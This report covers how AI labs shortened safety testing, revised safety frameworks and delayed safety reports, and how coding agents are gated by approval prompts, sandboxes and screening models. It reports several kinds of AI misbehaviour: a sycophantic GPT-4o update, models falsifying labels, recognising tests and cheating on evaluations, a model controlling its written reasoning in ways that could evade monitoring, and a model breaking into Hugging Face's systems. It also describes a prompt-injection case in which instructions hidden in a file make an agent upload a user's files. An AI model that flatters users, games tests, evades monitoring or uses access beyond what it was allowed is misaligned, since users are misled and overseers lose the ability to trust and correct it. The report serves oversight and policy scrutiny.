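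OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and so needed less time. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, thought OpenAI balanced speed and thoroughness well. It also said it tested models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

Automation is a reasonable defence of a shorter schedule. If a computer can mark in an hour the answers that took experts a week, the extra marking time was not a safeguard. The defence is weaker for the capability discovered two months into testing GPT-4, because someone had to find it before anyone could write an automatic test for it. Later models benefit from the tests devised for earlier ones, but a new kind of danger may again take months to find.

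The defence also doesn't address the article's complaint that OpenAI had hardly run one kind of test. The company had committed to building customised versions of its models to see how far someone could push them towards misuse. For example, engineers might train a model further on virology data and test whether it could help make a virus more transmissible. OpenAI had done this only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. The Decoder notes that the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, mentions a biological task that GPT-4o could solve after such training but gives no results for newer models.

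OpenAI said there was no agreed method for this work and that its own approach was the best it could manage. That may be true, but testing an old model does not show what a new one can do after the same training. The tests were expensive because they needed outside experts, special data, engineers and computing power. OpenAI did less of this testing, regardless of how many days it allowed for it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, warned that labs that skip such tests might underestimate the worst risks of their models.

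Former staff also objected that OpenAI tested checkpoints (versions saved before training ends) and then released slightly different versions. OpenAI called the tested and released versions "basically identical". If they were, the practice did little damage, but outsiders could not verify the claim. The article reports no harm from any of these shortcuts.

### The update that flattered users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about the failed April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

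The problem began in training, when a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked good by itself, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

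Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Its safety evaluations focused mostly on malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. Experts on the staff talked to the model to judge its behavior, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of people who had the old version.

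None of these tests specifically measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for a while, and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged the behaviour. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. But some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI weighed this impression against the favourable figures and released the update because the users who had tried it responded well. It later admitted that "this was the wrong call".

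The A/B test was a poor way to decide whether to release the update. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating to help decide on its release. If people reward flattery, a model that flatters them will do well in both training and testing. Running the same test for another month would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

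The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the model was clearly misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. For at least two days, therefore, anyone who used GPT-4o in ChatGPT could have been given the flattering version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, though not all of them would have used it that weekend.

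*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg. Someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them. The answer could have hurt someone who really had the disorder, so the example is good evidence that the update was dangerous, but it does not show how many people the update harmed.

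OpenAI's account doesn't mention a competitor or a deadline. The company gave too much weight to whether people enjoyed its product, which is different from hurrying to beat a rival. It gained nothing by releasing the update when it did, since users had the old version back within five days. Spending a few more days talking with the uneasy testers might have been less disruptive than releasing the update and withdrawing it.

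Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a release. It committed to blocking releases on the basis of testers' impressions even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small updates. It had expected this one to be subtle and hadn't announced it in advance.

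These promises address the failure better than a longer schedule would have, because they change what the company measures and whose warning can stop a release. There is some sign that the work continued. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with a much more capable model on 3 September 2026, reports tests of emotional reliance in long simulated conversations. The launch process in April 2025 did not cover emotional reliance.

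### How long outside testers had, 2023 to 2026

Labs publish the dates of outside testing more often than the dates of their own. The blogger miclchen collected the public figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, with help from an AI model, and spot-checked them. The table combines that list with the Financial Times's figure for GPT-4 and the system card's figure for GPT-6 Astra. It includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because that model also came out in 2026. UK AISI is the UK AI Security Institute. Apollo Research looks for deception by AI models, and SecureBio studies biological risks.

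| Model | Release | Outside testers | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various | About 6 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red teamers | About 10 weeks |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
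| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

The figures are only roughly comparable, because some count the days a group had access and others the days it worked, and because the groups did different kinds of testing. The two figures for o3 and o4-mini cover the same work, one from OpenAI and the other from METR.

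Still, the fall from months to weeks or days is too large for these differences to explain. Most of it had happened before the Financial Times published its story, since METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024. METR's time then grew, to three weeks with GPT-5. The short periods in 2026 were for other testers, so they don't show that OpenAI cut testing time again, but they are well below the standard in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, as miclchen quotes it, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. Of the models in the table released since September 2024, only GPT-5 may have come close. METR received a version of it four weeks before release, but it is unclear whether the access lasted until then.

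AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, also mentions 20 business days, but specifically for "substantially novel systems", which allows for a quicker check when a model resembles its predecessor. GPT-6 Astra hardly qualifies for a quicker check, since OpenAI calls it a significant step up in hacking ability and the first of its models to reach the most dangerous level for cybersecurity in its safety framework.

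Apollo decided against a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments it needed would have taken a significant amount of time. It had received one version of the model on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the model's release, and a second version two days later.

Testing and early use sometimes overlap. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026, it first gave the model to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). General release followed on 9 July, according to Callahan's *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway*. The request thus delayed general release by about two weeks.

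The labs' own work has meanwhile sped up. Days after releasing Astra, OpenAI reported that its AI agents produced more than three days of research output for every human day (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). At the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. His request is not evidence of why Apollo had three days with Astra.

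### Thirty thousand runs in three days

In three days of testing Astra, Apollo ran one experiment 30,000 times, more than any team could have read and scored by hand in that time. The model had to label data for simulated research on the welfare of AI models. OpenAI reports that it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of the other 20,000, where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model of the previous generation, had falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs.

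OpenAI's own automated tests were larger still. One part of its search for ways around Astra's safeguards used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, counting only the computing for the model under attack. That would take one chip almost 23 years, but a thousand chips could do it in a little over eight days. The length of a testing period therefore doesn't show how much testing was done, and on this point OpenAI's argument about automation holds up well. The company probably tests its models far more in total than it did in 2023.

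But Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra either way, because of the limited time and the model's awareness of being tested. In about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Another 30,000 runs of the same experiment would not have resolved this doubt, and Apollo would have needed time to design scenarios that the model could not recognise.

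UK AISI had a similar problem and said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It found that Astra had become much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour. But it did not finish testing whether the model could use this ability to evade monitoring while working as an agent. OpenAI published these limits and released the model anyway, relying on its own tests and other safeguards. In a simulation of about 54,000 coding tasks, for instance, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

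Automated tests can also be wrong in ways that only a person notices. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, a model had to pick out which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Staff who read the records found that some unfinished versions of Astra had worked out the number from a label left in the test's software. OpenAI is retiring the test, partly for this reason. It also corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions 19 days after release because someone had set up the test wrongly. There is no evidence that haste caused either mistake, but staff have little time to check tests if the schedule allows just enough time to run them.

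METR (2026) ran into a harder version of this problem in June, when it tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes.

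METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the general trend in AI progress. OpenAI had given METR the final version of the model, so the earlier complaint about checkpoints does not apply here. But OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report before publication, and METR warned readers against treating the exercise as formal oversight. METR said the review had not changed its conclusions.

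METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. METR wrote that it might worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. It thought that testing a model before release could never rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

Earlier in the year, METR had tried a different approach and run an assessment on its own timetable, so no product launch determined when it had to end. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models for the assessment, which ran from 16 February to 16 March.

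## Safety rules changed and safety reports delayed at OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic

A lab can also save time after testing by changing its safety framework or by releasing a model before its safety report. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their frameworks in 2025 and 2026, while Google and xAI released leading models weeks before their safety reports. All four companies had made their promises voluntarily, but in January 2026 a California law, SB 53, made some of those promises legally binding.

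### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, took effect in April 2025. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases such a model. A model at the Critical level would create a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards while it is still developing the model.

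The 2025 version also deals with competitors. If another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it may lower them only if:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
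- its safeguards remain more protective than the other company's, and it shares information to show this.

A reasonable argument for the clause is that OpenAI protects few people by refusing to help with a cyberattack if anyone can get the same help from an unprotected model. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted the sentence "we may adjust our requirements" from OpenAI's post announcing the framework. In the post, the conditions come immediately after that sentence.

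The conditions are weaker than they look, though. If a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could be "more protective" with very few of its own. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but OpenAI judges its own compliance. When one dangerous model is already available, releasing another may always seem to add little risk, and several companies could each make that judgement in turn.

Under a less noticed part of the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI must announce a change only when it formally adjusts its requirements, so the group could accept somewhat weaker protection because of a rival's model without an announcement. There is no evidence that this has happened.

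There is also no public sign that OpenAI has used the clause. Adopting it removed no safeguard, but it allows OpenAI to weaken one later. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped treating persuasion, such as a model's ability to spread political disinformation, as a danger covered by its framework. It now relies on rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using them for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society. The change replaced a required test before release with measures that mostly work afterwards.

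### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a table

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) describes AI coding as one of the industry's most closely watched races, and OpenAI believed it had just taken the lead. It was also the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53.

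The dispute concerns a table in the framework. The table requires OpenAI to have protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity. These protections guard against harm that the model itself might do, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work. The neighbouring column explains that strong hacking skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, could let a model get around OpenAI's own controls.

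OpenAI argued that it needed the extra protections only for a model with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second. The company acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the model's system card (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

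The Midas Project has the better reading of the table, which mentions autonomy in the description of the risk but does not make it a condition in the list of required safeguards. But elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments it may use to show that a misaligned model could not cause severe harm. So even if the requirement applied, good evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act alone for long might have helped OpenAI meet it.

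The strength of that evidence then matters more than the wording of the table. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) also says the model can "take on long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution." This does not refute OpenAI's judgement, because a long programming job differs from an unaided cyberattack, but it makes the judgement harder to accept on indirect tests alone.

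California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no ruling on the allegation is publicly known. The Midas Project says OpenAI left out a required safeguard, while OpenAI says the requirement never applied. OpenAI knew about the issue before release and disclosed its interpretation in the system card. The coding race gave OpenAI a reason to hurry, but no public evidence shows whether the race determined how it read the table, or how long the disputed protections would have taken to build.

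### OpenAI's framework meets a Critical model

Six months later OpenAI had to apply the stricter half of its framework. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which it was still developing. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

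OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. It also isolated the test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. The company could argue that these measures served as the missing standard, and that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating. Outsiders can't easily check that argument, because the 2025 framework does not define what a Critical standard would contain.

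The framework also says that OpenAI expected to update the policy before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announces that Astra had reached that level and still links to the April 2025 framework. The company released the model two days later. OpenAI had not promised to update the policy, but it had known for more than a year that the policy needed work before a model reached this level.

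OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). No new version appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible, its preparedness team, in July, but OpenAI replied that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

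In August OpenAI also accepted a loss of speed to monitor its models more closely. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, its chief scientist said, the company had underestimated what the model could do. It now requires monitoring during a major stage of training for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system checks the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed.

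The extra 20% of work is one sixth of the new total, though Constantin calls it "a fifth of the machine". On the same computers, a ten-week training run would take about twelve weeks. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training on models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. In this case, the company added a safeguard after an accident and accepted the delays.

### Google's 22 days

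Google first made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, without a model card. Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, called it Google's most intelligent model and said it had debuted in first place on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the launch.

Google had promised to report on such models. Nolan and Kahn (2025) write in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google, like OpenAI, promised the White House in July 2023 that it would publish a report on each major public release more powerful than existing models. The reports were to include safety evaluations and the results of attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Google made similar commitments under a G7 code that October and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

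Google said it had not published a model card for the March version because that version was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, gave this reason in an interview with TechCrunch. All Global News repeats the interview in *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*. Gülen (2025) also notes in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage.

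Google had announced the model to the world as better than its competitors, and the White House promise covered that sort of model. Calling it experimental would be a good reason if Google had given it only to a few dozen testers, but the label did not reduce the risk to people who used it in those three weeks.

Google also said that it had tested the model before release, and on 2 April it told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming". If Google did test the model, it delayed only the report. That is less dangerous than releasing an untested model but harder to excuse, because Google would already have had results that it could publish, even in a short preliminary form.

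The card Google eventually published was six pages long. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported that one AI governance expert found it "meager" and "worrisome". In the April card, Google promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". This promise is no longer in the introduction of the version updated on 9 May. Google still promised in that version to publish a detailed technical report once the 2.5 models became generally available, and it published a longer report in late June, about three months after the launch.

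In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that they asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed schedule, and to name the outside bodies that test each model. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute had examined Gemini 2.5. In April, it had not answered when asked whether government bodies had tested the model.

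Critics suspected that haste caused the delay. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure on these companies to be first had grown. The critics may be right, but no one inside Google has confirmed it, and Google could have saved at most the few days or weeks it takes to write a model card. Google has continued to revise its safety framework, publishing an update in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025) and adding a new class of capability levels to track in April 2026.

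### xAI's six weeks

OpenAI also released its research tool Deep Research weeks before the system card, and it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was not a frontier model. xAI went further when it launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. It billed the model as the most capable in the world but published no system card. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called this "reckless", and Boaz Barak of OpenAI also criticised it. Both worked for competitors, but they were criticising xAI for omitting a report that their own employers had usually published.

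Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published no results at the time, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the tests were serious or what the results were. This was worse because an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages, including praise for Hitler, on the social network X the day before the launch.

xAI's model card for Grok 4 is dated 20 August 2025, 42 days after the launch. It covers tests related to biological, chemical and cyber risks, and to the model's honesty. On the same date xAI issued a risk management framework to replace a draft from February. It had promised to finish that framework by May, and it had made the same Seoul commitments as Google.

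Like Google, xAI documented its testing only after releasing the model. But Google's model was covered by an existing testing policy, whereas xAI's policy was still a draft when Grok 4 came out. People deciding whether to use Grok 4 in July had neither test results nor a final policy to compare them with. No public statement by xAI shows that it delayed the model card in order to launch sooner. The company improved quickly, publishing cards for Grok 4 Fast in September and Grok 4.1 in November on the days it released them.

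### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the most explicit change. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safety measures in place in time. In an October 2024 version, it specified that if a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had, it would not continue training another model of equal or greater ability until that security was ready.

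Even that promise had exceptions. The 2023 policy made one for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe through reckless AI development. Under the 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent protections, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI adopted a very similar clause six months later.

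In version 3, published in February 2026, Anthropic replaced the general promise to pause with a much narrower one. Time magazine reported that month that the company would delay development if its leaders both believed it was ahead in the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new policy separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. It also commits the company to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals that outsiders can use to judge its progress.

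Anthropic publicly gave competition as one of its reasons. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if Anthropic alone stopped. The company also found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, saw little prospect of government action, and thought no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements by itself.

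Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, welcomed the greater openness. But he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. He took the change as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were falling behind the models.

Painter's objection is strong, because a fixed threshold gives staff something specific to cite when their managers want to continue. The condition about leading the race weakens the promise further, because a company in a close race can rarely be sure that it is ahead, so the duty to delay may lapse when competition is fiercest. Anthropic's argument about the pace-setters is reasonable too, but it depends on the untested assumption that a pause would not influence rivals or governments.

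Of the four companies, only Anthropic clearly removed a safeguard and named competition as a reason. It partly replaced the safeguard with more disclosure, which lets outsiders see a risk but does not stop anyone from taking it. There is no public record that the old promise ever halted a training run, so the change saved no known time when it was made. It does allow Anthropic to continue later, when the old policy would have required it to stop.

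### What SB 53 and the EU code require

California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the largest models. They must publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on a new model by the time they deploy it and report critical safety incidents to the state. They may not make misleading statements about their compliance. The law protects employees who report certain dangers or violations.

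The law lets each company decide what its framework contains. A California State Assembly analysis of an early draft calls this a "light-touch approach" and notes that the bill sets no particular standard for safety plans. According to a later Assembly analysis, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Without audits, the state depends mainly on employees, and on outsiders such as the Midas Project who compare a company's published policy with its conduct.

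A company that departs from its framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and a smaller share for a larger company. Several violations could cost more, and an official finding would damage a company's reputation with customers and governments. Before 2026, a lab that quietly ignored its own framework risked little more than bad publicity.

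Under a law like this, both Google's 22-day delay and xAI's 42-day delay might have been violations. Google could have argued that its "experimental" release was exempt, because SB 53 does not count a model as deployed if the company shares it mainly to develop or evaluate it. That argument would have been weak, since anyone could use the model and Google was advertising it as the best available.

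The EU code of practice is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, and xAI signed its chapter on safety and security. A signatory must give the EU's AI Office its safety framework. It must also submit a report on each of its most capable models by the time it puts the model on the European market, though a short delay is allowed in some cases. European regulators can therefore see material that a company does not publish. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

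OpenAI's response shows one limit of these duties. On 28 May 2026, less than four months after the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, that explains how it meets its legal obligations. This is now OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it prepared for the EU. The Preparedness Framework remains in use, including for practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic had similarly separated its legal document from its own policy in December 2025.

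The new OpenAI document describes the dangerous levels of hacking ability in much the same words as the old one. But instead of a table of required safeguards, it has a commitment to "appropriate" measures that keep risk at acceptable levels, and it calls most of the levels for loss of control over a model "exploratory". A complaint like the Midas Project's would be harder to bring under this text, because the document OpenAI names as its legal framework no longer contains the disputed requirement. The ban on misleading statements might still apply if OpenAI misdescribed how it follows the older policy. There is no evidence that OpenAI divided its policies for this reason, and it may have wanted one text that fitted two sets of laws.

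SB 53 also has a gap in its coverage of unreleased models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the break-in at Hugging Face fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. KQED reports that the models involved included one that OpenAI had not yet released. In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Calvin welcomed the specific request but found OpenAI's new enthusiasm "a little funny", because the company had fought an earlier California bill and supported SB 53 only after it was signed.

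Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its framework without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's minimum to Nolan as adopting a safety plan of one's choice, being honest about it and "changing it as needed". A company now takes a legal risk if it secretly breaks a published rule, but it can replace that rule with a vaguer one if it explains the change and accepts any criticism that follows.

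## AI agents running without a human check: coding tools and the 2026 test incidents

A programmer working with an agent can get an approval prompt many times an hour, while a lab consults its safety framework a few times a year. Many programmers have stopped reading these prompts or turned them off. Anthropic has measured what happens when they do, and when an automatic check replaces their approval. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute also ran tests in 2026 in which agents acted on real websites and against real people. Safeguards were missing in those tests too, but saving time seems to have had little to do with it.

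### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes and runs software on the user's computer. At launch it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. By Anthropic's count, people now spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. At one prompt every five minutes, that would be 240 prompts a week.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks. Users approved about 93% of prompts and paid less attention to each one as they saw more of them. The approval rate had risen to 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

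A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of what an agent asks to do is harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they were capable of refusing, although people reject plans for many reasons besides danger. Users' settings are better evidence than the approval rate. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance. Most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. One in four interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

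Users also loosen their control as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic found that experienced users do so roughly twice as often, but also interrupt the agent more while it works. Instead of checking each step, they intervene when something looks wrong. Growing trust may be only part of the reason. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces an Anthropic study, points out that the tool asks for approval by default, so some users may just have taken time to change a setting they never liked. Either way, intervening only when something looks wrong depends on someone being at the screen and noticing the problem.

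A controlled study gives better evidence about the prompts themselves. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the research company changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue made them worse, but most were missing the danger even before they had much chance to get tired. Real programmers may well do better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, but they would have to do much better for the prompt to be a reliable safeguard.

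### Restricted workspaces

Developers can reduce the number of permission prompts by limiting what the agent can reach. Claude Code's sandbox, a restricted workspace, lets the agent read files and change those inside the project folder, but blocks network access unless the user allows it. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold even if nobody is paying attention. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the agent needs limits on both file and network access. A hijacked agent with network access could send out any secret it could read. Blocking the network isn't enough, because an agent with free access to files could break out of the sandbox and open a connection.

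The change cut approval prompts by 84%. An agent that would have asked for approval 200 times would instead ask 32 times. At ten seconds per prompt, the user would spend a little over five minutes answering instead of 33. For actions inside the workspace, the protection also no longer depends on human attention.

Such a barrier still needs openings. Claude Cowork, a related product for office work, ran in an isolated virtual computer that had to contact Anthropic's servers. An outsider reported that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload the user's other files to a stranger's account through this permitted connection. A battlecruiser's magazine door had a similar weakness, since it had to be open for cordite to pass through. Anthropic added a filter that passes only requests carrying the session's own credentials. The company had written the faulty part itself, while the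 older isolation software around it, which many others had tested, held up.

A workspace also can't protect users from every harmful instruction they give. In February 2026 an Anthropic employee tested the company's defences by tricking a colleague into giving Claude Code harmful instructions. In 25 repeat trials, the agent sent out secret credentials 24 times. Only a tighter workspace would have stopped the leaks, because the request came from the user and looked like ordinary work.

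### Automatic screening

Many tasks need the network or files outside the project, and users soon tire of configuring exceptions. Anthropic developed auto mode for such tasks, with a separate AI model deciding whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once, and so do edits within the project, which the programmer can review and undo later. The remaining actions go to the screening model unless the user has already allowed them with a narrow rule. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reconsiders the action, reasoning at length.

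The screening model receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking a human for approval.

Anthropic measured the errors in an early version on three sets of actions:

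| Actions screened | Error | Quick decision only | With the second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look cuts false alarms from about 850 in 10,000 actions to about 40, but it lets through more of the dangerous ones. Anthropic could have kept the stricter setting, but it gave up some protection to avoid interruptions and published how much was lost. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the screening model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as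 permission.

A later version, shown the same 1,053 commands as the human testers, blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a person had approved. People stopped only six that it allowed. Keeping the human prompts as a second check would therefore have raised the total only to 943, adding almost nothing in this study.

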